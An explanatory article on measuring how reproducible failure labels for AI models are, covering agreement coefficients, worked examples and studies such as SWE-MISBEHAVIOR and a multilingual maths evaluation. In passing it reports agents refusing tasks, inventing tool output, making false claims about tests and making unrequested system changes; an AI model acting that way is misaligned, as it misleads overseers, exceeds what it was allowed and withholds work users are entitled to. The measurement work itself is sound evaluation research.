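# Reproducibility of failure labels for AI models: expert agreement, purity within a question, and stability when thresholds move

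## What failure labels are and what it means to reproduce them

A failure label, such as "stubborn error" or "invented tool output", is the type of failure assigned to an AI model's unsuccessful attempt at a task. A test of a language model traditionally yields one number, the share of tasks the model got right. Many researchers now also sort the failed attempts by type and publish how often each type occurs. Beesetty (2026), in *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, describes the usual method, in which researchers define some failure types, have a language model apply them to the records of failed attempts, and compare the percentages across models.

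If another person, or the same software with a slightly different prompt, would sort the same failures differently, a gap between the percentages for two models may come from the sorting rather than the models. Reproducibility is the extent to which labels come out the same when somebody assigns them again. Labels can be reassigned in several ways, and a set of labels can be highly reproducible under one of them but not under another.

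### Why evaluators label failures

A pass rate shows how often agents (models that act through tools over many steps) fail, but not why. *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, examines records of agents built on nine different models as they attempted 71 computer-security puzzles. One agent refused the task in 10% of its attempts, and another triggered its provider's policy-violation detector in 30%. Two called a tool in fewer than half of their turns, although the instructions required a call every turn. None of these behaviours shows that a model lacks the skill to solve the puzzles, but a pass rate doesn't distinguish them from inability.

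In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) collect more such cases, including a benchmark scoring bug that led to a 16% underestimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5. They also point out that a coding agent gets the same mark for failing on a syntax error as for deleting an entire repository branch.

Labels also separate models that fail for different reasons. In *Coherence Collapse*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) sorted failed attempts to repair real software bugs. In 68.1% of GPT-5's failures, the agent found and edited the right functions but still wrote a bad repair. It failed to open enough of the right files in only 6.7% of its failures, compared with 41.1% for the much smaller Qwen3-8B. A better file search would therefore do little to help GPT-5 with these bugs.

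Reproducibility matters more when labels decide what a model trains on, because assigning the labels to different steps would change the training material. In *MiRL*, Tian, Khan and colleagues (2026) ran a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on 2,017 command-line tasks and collected 12,746 wrong steps. Claude Opus 5 grouped the steps into types, and eight types, among them "Makes false claims about tests", covered 52.1% of the steps. The researchers then trained the model from points just before such steps, rewarding it only if it passed the task's tests and avoided the labelled misbehaviour. On new examples, the trained model repeated the misbehaviours 43% to 57% less often. This is some evidence that the labels correspond to real kinds of failure, though language models also judged whether a misbehaviour had recurred.

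### Questions, runs and transcripts

A question is one task that the evaluator sets. A run is one attempt by a model at one question, and a transcript is the written record of that run. For an agent, the transcript contains the instructions, the agent's messages, its tool calls and whatever the tools returned. Language models usually answer with some randomness, so evaluators often run a question several times. The AI Security Institute had 6,390 transcripts from nine models and 71 puzzles, which works out at ten runs per model per puzzle.

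A failure label can describe a single run or a question, and the two kinds need different evidence. A reader can spot invented tool output in a single transcript, because the agent reports a result that no tool returned. If "stubborn error" means that the model repeatedly makes the same mistake on a question, assigning that label requires more than one run.

*PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (2026), a benchmark of 200 multiple-choice questions for agents that operate a scientific simulator, ran a GPT-5.1 agent on every question more than once. The agent was always right on 42 questions, always wrong on 40 and inconsistent on the other 118. A single run would have hidden the inconsistency by marking each of those 118 questions right or wrong. Even a few reruns can produce a misleading label. An agent that solves a question one time in five will fail four times in a row about 41% of the time, and would then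 be wrongly labeled "always wrong" on that question.

Question labels are also used in training. Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, looked at training questions that earlier work had classed as hard because the model solved them in at most a tenth of its runs. When they sampled the unchanged model again, it solved some of these questions in more than a tenth of its runs, so they no longer counted as hard.

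### People, prompts and rules

The labeller is whatever assigns the labels. It uses a labelling scheme, which consists of the categories, their definitions and the procedure for applying them.

The oldest way to label failures is to have a person apply a codebook, a document that defines each category and gives criteria for using it. For *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), researchers drew up a codebook of 12 failure modes from reports of incidents involving AI agents. Two of them then coded 139 incidents independently, assigning each incident every mode that the reports supported. Without a codebook, annotators can describe the same faults very differently. In *TeXFix-Bench* (2026), two annotators described the same 168 faults in document source files in their own words. One used 22 labels and the other used 120 phrases, many of which applied to barely more than one fault. Even after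 the researchers merged synonyms into 18 categories, the two annotators agreed on only 41% of the faults.

Reading transcripts is slow, so many teams put the codebook in a prompt and have a language model assign the labels. In *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), GPT-4o sorted analyses of failed runs into a two-level scheme. For the category "Domain Knowledge Gap", the prompt gave this test: "Would a domain expert have avoided this mistake? If yes, classify here." A domain expert would also avoid most calculation mistakes, which the scheme puts in a separate category, "Implementation Bug". The number of failures in each category will therefore depend partly on how literally GPT-4o applies the test.

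A fixed rule with numerical thresholds requires judgement when the thresholds are chosen, but not when each failure is labelled. Kim and colleagues set each threshold at one half. They start from the files and functions that the correct repair for each bug changes. For every failed run, a program computes the share of those files that the agent opened, the share of those functions that it looked at, and the share that it edited. The failure is "Search" if the agent opened less than half of the files. Otherwise, it is "Read" if the agent looked at less than half of the functions, "Edit-Target" if it looked at enough functions but edited less than half, and "Edit-Quality" in all remaining cases.

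### ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas

Language models now do this work at a scale that human coders could not match. *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues, 2026) presents a labelling procedure, ErrorMap, and ErrorAtlas, the list of 17 error categories it produced from 83 models on 35 datasets. The labeller is gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights. For each wrong answer, it receives the question, any reference answer, and up to three correct answers by other models. It lists what a correct solution requires, checks the wrong answer against each requirement, and writes a short title for the first major error. The same model then merges the titles into categories over several rounds and puts each failure into exactly one category. It processed a sample of about a tenth of each model's failures on each dataset, some 7,000 in all, in roughly three hours.

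The most common category was "Missing Required Element", at 15.56% of errors, followed by "Logical Reasoning Error" at 9.09%. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues conclude that researchers have paid too little attention to omissions. This conclusion about models holds only if another reasonable attempt to label the same failures would also have found so many omissions.

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues had a second language model choose between the assigned category and another drawn at random. It chose the assigned category in 92% of trials, but that is a low bar because a random category will often have nothing to do with the failure. Their test with reworded prompts is more revealing. They read 100 pairs of error titles by hand, one from the original prompt and one from a variant. In 45 pairs, the underlying idea was the same, though one title covered only part of the other. In 30, the titles differed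 in how specific they were. In the remaining 25, the titles named different errors.

A quarter is a lot for a change of wording. These were the free-form titles, so some of the 25 pairs might still have ended up in the same category at the later stage, but the experiment doesn't show how many. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues call error categories "inherently soft" and give the example of a model writing that mRNA carries amino acids to the ribosome. One careful reader could file this under factual errors and another under confusion about the roles of molecules.

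### Reproducibility and validity

A label is valid if it picks out the failure it names. Reproducible labels can lack validity, and Beesetty found a clear example in a multilingual set of maths problems. In the English version of one problem, a man's dogs have "13 puppies with spots" each, and the right answer is that 801 of 900 animals, or 89%, have spots. The Bengali and Chinese translations leave out the spots on those puppies, which changes the answer to 99 out of 900, or 11%. Models working from the Bengali text answered 11%.

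When an answer was wrong, the labelling model, Claude Sonnet 5, looked for a flaw in the reasoning. Across 32 Bengali and Chinese answers to two versions of this problem, it assigned "Compositional Collapse", Beesetty's term for mentioning a necessary part of a problem and then dropping or misusing it, 27 times. Native speakers judged the same answers in two independent rounds and found the pattern 4 times and 8 times. Even if Sonnet 5 had returned the same 27 labels on every repetition, making them perfectly reproducible, it would still have blamed the models for a translator's mistake.

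The gap is even clearer with fixed rules, which always give the same output for the same input. *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* (2026) examines models compressed by storing their internal numbers with fewer bits, and sorts their failures with a program that tries rules in order until one matches. A new implementation, written from the description of the rules, reproduced the published counts exactly. But in 35 of 46 failures by one heavily compressed model, there was evidence for more than one type of failure, so the order of the rules decided the label, and reproducing the counts doesn't show that this order was a good one.

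Models' answers can also be consistent but wrong. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026), 5.24% of 23,170 observations were wrong answers that stayed highly consistent when the question's wording changed but its meaning didn't.

Disagreement also doesn't show which side is right. Beesetty had no independent source of truth for checking either Sonnet 5 or the native speakers, and so concludes only that the people did not reproduce the model's labels. Reading the faulty translations was necessary to explain part of the disagreement.

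Poor reproducibility does limit validity, though. If a scheme allows one label per failure and two labellers choose different ones, at least one of them is wrong. This is a good reason to check reproducibility first, and reproducibility is also much easier to measure than validity.

### What changes when someone labels again

A researcher tests the reproducibility of a failure label by changing either the labeller, the model's behaviour or the definition of the category, and keeping everything else the same.

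One test of reproducibility is whether an expert gives the same labels when working from the same transcripts and definitions as the original labeller. *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2026) reports such a test on 300 failed answers. Two human annotators, choosing among six labels, agreed on 213. After they resolved their disagreements, the study's automatic rules matched the final label on 154 answers, just over half. Researchers report such results as percent agreement or as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance.

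Reproducibility can also mean that a model's repeated failures on the same question get the same label when the labeller and the definitions stay fixed. The usual measure is within-question purity, the share of a question's labelled failures that carry its most common label. Purity can be low even when every label is accurate, because an agent might refuse a task in one run, give up in the next and miscalculate in a third. It can also be low because an erratic labeller gives different labels to the same recurring failure. Purity is therefore hard to interpret until someone has checked the labeller against an expert.

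A failure label can also change when a threshold moves slightly, even if the transcripts and the rest of the rule stay the same. In the bug-repair data of Kim and colleagues, the correct repair touches about two functions on average. If a repair touches exactly two and the agent looked at one of them, its share is one half, which meets a cut-off of 0.5 but not 0.7. Raising the cut-off can therefore change the failure from "Edit-Target" to "Read", although the agent did nothing different. Kim and colleagues sorted their runs again at 0.3 and 0.7, and "Edit-Quality" remained the largest category for all five of the stronger models. This supports their main finding about those models but is weaker evidence about categories in the middle of the sequence, such as "Read". When the cut-off rises, "Read" loses some runs to "Search" and gains others from the categories after it, so its size can stay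 about the same while its members change. To detect this, a researcher has to compare the two lists of runs, usually with the Jaccard index, which measures how far two sets overlap.

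## Percent agreement with experts and its correction for chance

Percent agreement is the share of failures to which a labeller and an expert, working separately, give the same label. It is easy to compute, but it can be high even when the labels carry no information. Suppose 5% of an agent's failures involve invented tool output. A labeller that always answers "no invented output" will match a perfect expert on 95% of the failures.

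Labellers who use both answers can also agree often by chance. In a worked example from *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, two observers agree on 68% of subjects even though their ratings are statistically independent, meaning that knowing one observer's rating doesn't help predict the other's.

Statisticians have proposed several coefficients that correct percent agreement for chance. These coefficients estimate chance agreement differently, so for a rare failure type the same labels can score 0.29 on one and 0.91 on another.

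### How the coefficients are defined

The simplest case has two labels. An item is positive if a labeller puts it in the category of interest, and negative otherwise. A scheme with many categories reduces to this case when a researcher looks at one category at a time. Three of the common coefficients then have the same form:

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The numerator is the agreement beyond chance, and the denominator is the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Perfect agreement gives 1, agreement no better than chance gives 0, and agreement worse than chance gives a negative number. Observed agreement is the percent agreement written as a fraction, so the three differ only in how they estimate chance agreement.

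Jacob Cohen introduced kappa in *A Coefficient of Agreement for Nominal Scales* (1960). The chance agreement used in kappa depends on how often each labeller uses each label. If one labeller calls 10% of items positive and an expert calls 20% positive, random labelling at those rates would make both say "positive" on 2% of items (0.1 × 0.2) and both say "negative" on 72% (0.9 × 0.8), for a total chance agreement of 0.74.

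PABAK, short for "prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa", does not use these rates. For two labels, it sets chance agreement at one half, so the formula simplifies to twice the observed agreement minus 1. Ted Byrt and colleagues proposed it in 1993, but it gives the same number as the older G-index, which sets chance agreement at 1/q for q labels.

AC1 comes from *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (Gwet, 2008). Gwet assumes that labellers guess on some items and label the rest correctly. Chance agreement is the probability that at least one labeller guesses and the two labels match. For two labels, Gwet puts the probability of a match after a guess at one half. The frequency of guessing is harder to know, so Gwet approximates it from the labels as 4p(1 − p), where p is the average share of items that the two labellers call positive. This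 is 1 when the labels are equally common and approaches 0 as p approaches 0 or 1. Multiplying by one half gives a chance agreement of 2p(1 − p). *High Agreement and High Prevalence* gives the formula for more than two labels, which is the sum of p(1 − p) over all labels, divided by the number of labels minus one.

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. Expected disagreement is how often the two labels would differ in pairs drawn at random from both labellers' pooled labels. Alpha also works with more than two labellers, missing labels and numerical scales. For two labellers and a large sample, it is usually close to kappa.

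Positive agreement is twice the number of items that both labellers call positive, divided by the total number of positive labels they gave. It excludes items that both call negative and does not correct for chance. Negative agreement is the same calculation for negative labels. Cicchetti and Feinstein recommended reporting both.

### Two sets of labels with 92% agreement

Suppose an automated labeller and an expert each label the same 100 failures for two categories, one rare and one common, and agree on 92 for each.

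| | Rare category | Common category |
|---|---|---|
| Both positive | 2 | 46 |
| Both negative | 90 | 46 |
| Only the labeller positive | 4 | 4 |
| Only the expert positive | 4 | 4 |
| Percent agreement | 92% | 92% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.29 | 0.84 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.29 | 0.84 |
| PABAK | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| AC1 | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| Positive agreement | 0.33 | 0.92 |
| Negative agreement | 0.96 | 0.92 |

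For the common category, each rater calls 50 items positive and 50 negative. Chance agreement is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5 for kappa, 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5 for AC1, and 0.5 by definition for PABAK. All three coefficients therefore equal 0.42 / 0.5 = 0.84.

For the rare category, each rater calls 6 items positive and 94 negative. Kappa's chance agreement is 0.06² + 0.94² = 0.887, nearly all of it from items that both would call negative. The most agreement possible beyond chance is therefore 0.113. The raters' observed agreement is 0.92, which exceeds chance by 0.033, so kappa is 0.033 / 0.113 = 0.29. AC1's chance agreement is 2 × 0.06 × 0.94 = 0.113, so the most agreement possible beyond chance is 0.887. The observed agreement exceeds chance by 0.807, so AC1 is 0.807 / 0.887 = 0.91.

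The two chance figures, 0.887 and 0.113, add up to 1, as they always do when there are two labels and both labellers use them at the same rates. A lopsided split means under kappa that matches come easily by luck, but under AC1 it is evidence that the labellers seldom guessed. The two coefficients therefore move in opposite directions as a category gets rarer, while PABAK stays the same because its formula does not include the split.

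### Is a low kappa an artefact or a warning?

Feinstein and Cicchetti (1990), in *High agreement but low Kappa*, described this behaviour and also showed that, when one label dominates, kappa can be higher if the two labellers use the labels at different rates. In the rare category above, suppose the labeller called 10 items positive and the expert called only 2 of those positive, so that all eight disagreements went one way. Percent agreement would still be 92%, but kappa would rise slightly, from 0.29 to 0.31, even though the labeller would be overcounting the category fivefold. Krippendorff's alpha would not change, because it pools the two labellers' labels.

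Gwet regards the low values as an artefact and gives an example in which two raters label 125 people "+" or "−". Both raters label 118 people "+" and they disagree about the other 7, which makes 94.4% agreement. Scott's pi, a close relative of kappa that averages the two raters' label frequencies, is −0.03. Gwet finds this counterintuitive and expects high reliability. But one rater labelled two people "−" and the other labelled five different people "−", so if "−" is the label that matters, the raters did not reproduce it for anyone.

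Gwet also argues, more generally, that a coefficient is measuring the wrong thing if it drops sharply while the labellers remain just as skilled. If two labellers are each right 95% of the time, on positive and negative items alike, and make their errors independently, they will agree on 90.5% of items at any prevalence. When half of the items are truly positive, kappa and AC1 are both 0.81. When only 2% are, kappa falls to 0.25 and AC1 rises to 0.89.

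This complaint is fair if the aim is to measure the labellers' skill, but much less convincing if the aim is to count failures. Out of 1,000 failures, 20 would truly belong to the rare category. Each labeller would find 19 of them and wrongly add 49 of the other 980. Nearly three quarters of the positive labels would be wrong, and the reported share of the category would be 6.8% instead of 2%. A researcher should take the low kappa seriously as a warning of this problem, which an AC1 of 0.89 would hide.

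AC1 also assumes that a guess is equally likely to be positive or negative, and Gwet concedes that this may not always hold. Someone unsure whether a transcript contains a rare failure will probably guess that it does not. The labeller that always answers "no invented output" is the extreme case. If the expert finds invented output in 5% of failures, that labeller's kappa is 0 and its AC1 is 0.95.

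Kappa is unstable when a category is rare, as those who see an artefact argue. In the rare category above, kappa would have been 0.42 if the expert had also called positive one of the items that only the labeller flagged, and 0.13 if the expert had rejected one of the two shared positives. The same changes move AC1 by only about 0.01. But kappa varies this much because the sample contains so few positive items, and switching to another coefficient doesn't add any. For a claim about how often a rare failure occurs, positive agreement with an interval that reflects this uncertainty is more useful than any chance-corrected coefficient.

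### Rare violations by coding agents

The problem is easy to find in published failure labels. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 11 ways in which coding agents overstep their task, uses a language model to judge four of them. "File Read" means the agent skipped files it needed or opened ones it didn't. "Instruction Following" means it failed to do the task. "Environment Integrity" covers needless changes to the system, such as installing packages, and "Resource Exhaustion" covers waste, such as repeating a failing command. To choose a judge, the researchers had three people label 200 runs, took the majority label, and compared it with the labels of three models.

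| Judge | File Read | Instruction Following | Environment Integrity | Resource Exhaustion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 96.5%, kappa 0.85 | 72.0%, kappa 0.37 | 92.5%, kappa −0.01 | 93.5%, kappa −0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85.0%, kappa 0.08 | 68.5%, kappa −0.12 | 98.0%, kappa −0.01 | 98.0%, kappa −0.01 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 85.0%, kappa −0.01 | 70.5%, kappa −0.03 | 74.0%, kappa −0.01 | 48.0%, kappa 0.01 |

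Do and colleagues describe the agreement on "Environment Integrity" and "Resource Exhaustion" as strong. They attribute the kappas at or below zero largely to how rare these violations are, which pushes chance agreement close to 1 and so "mechanically" lowers kappa.

Violations are rare, which explains the high percentages, but the kappas are still informative. Kappa is negative only when the number of runs both raters marked as violations, times the number both marked as non-violations, is less than the product of the two kinds of mismatch. On "Environment Integrity", Gemini and the human majority matched on 185 runs and differed on 15. If they had agreed on even one violation, the product of the matches would be at least 1 × 184 = 184, while the product of the mismatches could be at most 7 × 8 = 56. The negative kappa therefore means they agreed on no violations.

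Only one set of counts fits the percentages and kappas of all three judges. The human majority found one environment violation in the 200 runs. Gemini missed it and flagged 14 other runs. Gemini's AC1 on "Environment Integrity" would be 0.92. On "Resource Exhaustion", the majority found three cases, and Gemini missed all three and flagged ten other runs.

Different instructions may explain some of the gap on "Resource Exhaustion". Do and colleagues told the human annotators to count waste only when it was clearly unnecessary and to treat ambiguous cases as no violation. Gemini's prompt lists examples of waste, such as "taking an unreasonable number of iterations/steps", but has no rule for ambiguous cases. The researchers also read the judges' reasoning and found that most disagreements came from runs with exceptionally long logs.

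Gemini-3-Flash then produced the published rates, including environment violations in 53% of one agent's runs on tasks that involved executing or testing code. The check gives that figure almost no support, because the sample of 200 contained one human-confirmed violation and Gemini missed it. The check doesn't refute the figure either, since violations may be far more common on those tasks than in the sample.

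On "File Read", the rarity of one label can't be the main reason for the low kappas, because Gemini reached a kappa of 0.85 and Claude only 0.08 on the same 200 runs, compared with the same human labels. The counts imply that a judge could have reached about 85% agreement by giving every run the more common label, and Claude and DeepSeek did no better than that. Here kappa separated the one good judge from the two poor ones far more clearly than percent agreement did.

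### Legal experts who rated nearly everything highly

A low kappa matters less when nobody needs the rare label. In *From Judgments to Issues*, Piccioli, Santin and colleagues (2026) used a language model, DeepSeek V3, to split Italian tax-court judgments into separate legal issues and summarise each one. Two tax-law experts then rated the output for 28 issues on scales from 1 to 5. Agreement on these quality ratings is calculated the same way as agreement on failure types.

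The researchers chose AC2 as their main chance-corrected coefficient. AC2 is a version of AC1 for ordered scales that gives partial credit when ratings are close. With their weights, ratings one point apart on a five-point scale get about 94% of full credit. AC2 was between 0.93 and 1.00 on all nine scales. Kappa, which they reported in an appendix, ranged from 0.74 for the quality of the legal language down to −0.11 for the form of the summaries. On one scale, both experts gave every issue a 5, which left kappa undefined (zero divided by zero).

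The experts gave identical ratings for the form of the summaries on 22 of the 28 issues and differed by one point on the other 6. Their average ratings were 4.86 and 4.93, so one expert gave four 4s and the other gave two, with 5s for everything else. Both rated the summaries highly, but since there were six 4s and six disagreements, they never gave a 4 to the same summary.

Piccioli and colleagues wanted to show that the output was generally good, and the high AC2 is a reasonable statistic for that purpose. It would be a poor one for a study of what was wrong with the imperfect summaries, which is closer to what researchers do with failure labels.

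Positive agreement is sometimes the only option, as the same study shows. Before seeing the model's output, the two experts listed the legal issues in 20 judgments. One expert found 47 issues, and the other found 37, all of them among the 47. Nobody can count the issues that both experts correctly left off their lists, so kappa and AC1 cannot be computed. Positive agreement can be computed from the lists alone, and it is 2 × 37 / (47 + 37) = 0.88. Machine-learning papers, including this study, call the same quantity the F1 score.

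### Twenty matches out of twenty

Even perfect agreement can be weak evidence if the sample is small. Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, sorted 50 incidents involving deployed AI systems into six classes, such as "Infrastructure" and "Safety & Compliance". An engineer at Meta relabelled 20 of the incidents using only the class definitions and incident descriptions. All 20 labels matched Bajaj's, so kappa was 1.00. Chance agreement was only 0.21 because the sample was spread over several classes, so the prevalence problem does not arise.

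The agreement figure is uncertain because it is based on only 20 incidents. If two labellers would agree on 90% of incidents in the long run, they would still match on all 20 in about 12% of such samples. The usual textbook margin of error misses this uncertainty because it depends on p(1 − p)/n, where p is the observed agreement and n is the number of incidents, so it is zero when p is 1.

The Wilson interval avoids the problem by asking which long-run rates are compatible with the observed result. Its limits are

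[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. When every item matches, the upper limit is 1 and the lower limit simplifies to n / (n + z²). For Bajaj's sample, this is 20 / 23.84, or about 84%. With the same chance agreement of 0.21, agreement of 84% would mean a kappa of about 0.80.

If every label matches, the lower limit reaches 90% with 35 incidents, 95% with 73, and 99% with 381. Each class needs its own sample. Twenty incidents over five classes average four per class, and four matches out of four give a lower limit of only 51%.

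A confidence interval does not capture all the uncertainty in Bajaj's result. The engineer wrote a study that Bajaj cites, as Bajaj discloses, and two people who work on the same subject may share assumptions that other experts would not. The engineer marked four incidents as ambiguous but still chose Bajaj's class for each one. Two of these involved invented legal advice or citations, which could count as a model failure or a compliance failure, and both labellers classed them by their consequences. Bajaj takes the agreement on these four incidents as strong evidence that the classes are clear. It is encouraging, but four cases are too few to show that other experts would class them the same way.

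The Wilson interval also assumes that the items are independent. Failed runs on the same question often resemble one another, so an expert who disagrees with the labeller about one will probably disagree about several. Piccioli and colleagues had the same problem with issues from the same judgment. They handled it by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing new samples from the data and recalculating the result. They drew whole judgments instead of single issues, so the interval reflects the similarity within each judgment. Their interval for the experts' agreement on issues runs from 79% to 98%. The equivalent for failure labels is to draw whole questions with all their runs.

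### What to report

The most useful thing to publish is the full table of counts, with the labeller's categories along one side and the expert's along the other. It takes up little space, and readers can compute any coefficient they prefer from it. They can also see whether the labeller and the expert ever put the same case in a rare category, which takes some algebra to work out in *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*.

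Each category needs its own agreement figure because a few large categories can dominate an overall coefficient. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* proposes a version of kappa for many categories and recommends also calculating it for each category, because the overall value can hide a category with low kappa despite high agreement. For a rare category, positive agreement is easier to interpret than kappa. If a study also reports AC1, readers should not compare it with another study's kappa. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns that terms such as "substantial", which Landis and Koch assigned to ranges of kappa, don't carry over to AC1.

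When a category is rare, a random sample small enough for an expert to label will contain too few cases to measure agreement well. The teaching page *Effect of "Prevalence" on Kappa* suggests balancing positive and negative cases when planning a reliability study. For failure labels, a researcher could give the expert extra runs that the labeller flagged, mixed with unflagged runs, without revealing which are which. The unflagged runs are necessary because any cases the labeller missed will be among them. Balancing the sample raises kappa, so the researcher has to report how the runs were chosen. The researcher also has to weight the results back to the original proportions before estimating how common the failure is.

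Every agreement figure needs an interval. For the rare category in the worked example, the interval for percent agreement is 85% to 96%. The interval for positive agreement is much wider, because only 10 items received a positive label from the labeller or the expert, and only 2 of those received it from both. Applying the Wilson formula to 2 out of 10 and converting the limits to positive agreement gives a range of 0.11 to 0.68 around the estimate of 0.33. A hundred labelled failures are enough to show that the labeller and the expert usually agree that this failure is absent, but far too few to show how well they agree when either of them thinks it is present.

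## How far experts and automated labellers agree in practice

In published comparisons, agreement between people and automated labellers ranges from barely better than chance to nearly perfect. Low agreement can come from a vague category, badly worded instructions, a weak labelling model or a faulty test question, and comparing one person with one model can't show which of these caused it. Beesetty's multilingual maths study is more informative than most because it includes further comparisons that narrow down the cause.

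### Native speakers and an automated labeller

Beesetty gave twelve models grade-school maths problems in eleven languages and analysed 2,316 of their answers. Claude Sonnet 5 compared each answer with a reference and looked for Compositional Collapse. Collapse was recorded as the most common failure in each of the twelve models, but this ranking also depended on the order in which a program tested for the failure categories.

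Native speakers then judged 179 of the answers, one reviewer per language. They first decided whether the final answer was right. If it was wrong, they decided whether the model had identified a key detail and then dropped or misused it, the pattern that defines Collapse. The reviewers had a plain-language definition of this pattern and one invented example, but did not know the category's name or Sonnet 5's verdicts.

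The native speakers and Sonnet 5 agreed in 97.8% of cases on whether the answer was right (kappa 0.932). All four disagreements involved text that broke off early, either in the reviewer's copy or in the model's output. The reviewers could evidently read the answers and follow the problems.

The reviewer and Sonnet 5 judged 142 answers to be wrong, and their agreement about Collapse on these was close to chance. Both found it in 38 answers, and neither found it in 34. Sonnet 5 alone found it in 56, and the reviewer alone in 14. They therefore agreed on 50.7% of the answers, while random labelling at the same rates would give 45.7% agreement, so kappa is 0.093. The choice of coefficient makes little difference because neither label is rare, and AC1 is 0.015 and PABAK is 0.014.

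Sonnet 5 also applied the label more often than the native speakers did, 94 times compared with 52, a ratio of 1.81. This ratio describes only the sample, because Beesetty had balanced the sample on Sonnet 5's labels.

### Why one reviewer per answer was not enough

A kappa of 0.093 could arise because the category is so vague that any two labellers would disagree about it, or because people apply it consistently but Sonnet 5 applies it differently. The first round could not distinguish these explanations because only one person judged each answer.

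Beesetty therefore had a second native speaker of each language rate the same 142 answers without seeing any earlier labels. The second reviewers marked 21 answers as "Unclear". On the other 121, they matched the first reviewers 83.5% of the time, with a kappa of 0.659 (95% interval 0.51 to 0.79). Only the first reviewer found Collapse in 9 of the 20 disagreements, and only the second did in the other 11.

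| Labellers compared | Answers | Percent agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| First and second native speakers | 121 | 83.5% | 0.66 |
| Sonnet 5 and first native speakers | 121 | 50.4% | 0.07 |
| Sonnet 5 and second native speakers | 121 | 52.1% | 0.09 |
| Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 121 | 69.4% | 0.33 |
| Sonnet 5 with the human instructions, and first native speakers | 106 | 77.4% | 0.54 |
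| Sonnet 5 with the human instructions, and second native speakers | 106 | 82.1% | 0.64 |
| Sonnet 5 with the human instructions, and with its original prompt | 106 | 58.5% | 0.20 |

The two groups of people agreed reasonably well, so the fault had to lie mostly in the automated labelling. If their kappa had also been about 0.1, the sensible response would have been to rewrite the category or drop it. Leaving out the 21 "Unclear" answers raises the reviewers' measured agreement somewhat. Counting them all as "no" gives a kappa of 0.650, and counting them all as "yes" gives 0.467. Even the lower figure is several times higher than either group's agreement with Sonnet 5.

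A second model would have been a poor substitute for the second person. Given the same prompt as Sonnet 5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with it at 0.33 but with the two sets of native speakers at only 0.06 and 0.09. An evaluator who compared only the two models would have seen modest agreement without learning that people labelled the same answers quite differently from the models. A third model, Qwen2.5-32b, erred in the opposite direction and found Collapse in 13.2% of the answers, compared with about 41% for the people.

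### The same model with the human instructions

Beesetty then gave Sonnet 5 the exact instructions that the native speakers had used. Sonnet 5 and both reviewers all gave a definite label to 106 answers. On these answers, Sonnet 5's kappa with the second reviewers was 0.636, compared with 0.147 for its original labels. It now found Collapse about as often as the people did. Its agreement with its own earlier labels was only 0.197, so rewording the task changed the labels far more than replacing the native speakers had.

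The two sets of instructions differed in at least four ways. The original prompt counted a part of the problem that the model had "noticed or invented", while the human version covered only noticing. The original also told the labeller to check every answer for every failure type, which may encourage it to find something, while the people answered a single yes-or-no question. Only the people were given an example, and only Sonnet 5 was explicitly told to judge against the reference answer. All four changed at once, so the experiment doesn't show which mattered.

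Sonnet 5 could now also label an answer "Unclear", and it did so for 26 of the 142 answers. This removed some hard cases, but it can't explain the improvement, because the original labels did badly on the remaining answers.

The most serious reservation is that both sets of native speakers saw the same example, as did Sonnet 5 in the second test. It was a very clear case, in which a solution works out a quantity and then leaves it out of the final step. Labellers who modelled their judgments on it may have agreed because they shared the same narrow reading of the category. Beesetty therefore claims only that people can reproduce the label "under this definition and example", and suggests another round with a different example or none. The shared example also makes it harder to tell who was right, because if the category was meant to be broader than the example, some of Sonnet 5's extra labels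 may have been correct.

A smaller limitation is that each round had only one reviewer per language (Beesetty for Telugu in the first), so a strict reviewer and an unusual language look the same in the data. The first-round reviewers could answer "Not sure" but never did in 179 judgements, while the second-round reviewers used "Unclear" 21 times, so the two rounds probably worked somewhat differently. The problems came from only eight templates, and the human reviewers checked only one category. These limitations are unlikely to explain the gap between 0.09 and 0.64, but there is no reason to expect the same figures for other categories.

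### How the disagreement exposed a faulty translation

Sonnet 5's extra labels were concentrated in three languages and one part of the test. In Telugu, Swahili and Bengali, it applied the Collapse label 57 to 71 percentage points more often than the native speakers did. In the other eight languages, the differences averaged roughly zero. Bengali and Telugu appeared only in one part of the test, which consisted of two versions of a single problem but supplied 57 of the 142 wrong answers. Sonnet 5 applied the label 4.18 times as often as the native speakers in that part and 1.17 times as often elsewhere.

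This led Beesetty to read the problem in each language and discover that the Bengali and Chinese versions left out the puppies' spots. All twelve models had scored zero on it in both languages. An automatic check of the numbers in each translation had missed the error because all the numbers were still there. One of the second reviewers, who knew nothing of this analysis, had written beside a Chinese answer that the model treated the puppies as unspotted "because spots were not mentioned". Sonnet 5 had labelled the same answer Collapse.

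The faulty translation explains much of the excess but not the low agreement. Without that part of the test, 85 wrong answers remain. Sonnet 5 found Collapse in 48 of them and the native speakers in 41, but kappa was only 0.180, which implies that both found it in just 27 of the same answers. Labellers can therefore reach similar totals while labelling largely different failures. That matters to anyone who reads the labelled failures to find their causes or uses them for training. It might matter less for ranking models by how often they fail in this way, but Beesetty had too few answers per model to test this.

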